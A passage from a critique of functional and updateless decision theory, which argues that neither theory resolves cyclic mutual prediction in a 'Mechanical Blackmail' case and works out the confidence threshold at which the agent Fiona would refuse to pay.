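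This is a serious gap in FDT, because Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a unified account of rational choice for single agents and for games. In their graph for Mechanical Blackmail, an arrow runs from Fiona's decision function to the blackmailer's prediction. If Fiona also decides by predicting the blackmailer's policy, another arrow has to run back, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for choosing an output when the arrows form a loop. UDT doesn't solve this problem either. The best policy by an agent's earliest probabilities may be to pay if she then thought most blackmailers had already committed themselves, or to refuse if she thought most were still watching to see what she would do.

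Fiona can at least calculate how sure she would need to be, in the same way as for indiscriminate blackmailers. Ignoring false alarms, she refuses only if, before any threat, she was more than 99.9% sure that the blackmailer would drop the demand if they foresaw a refusal. If the blackmailer can give her a reputation-based reason to doubt this by even slightly more than 0.1%, she will pay.
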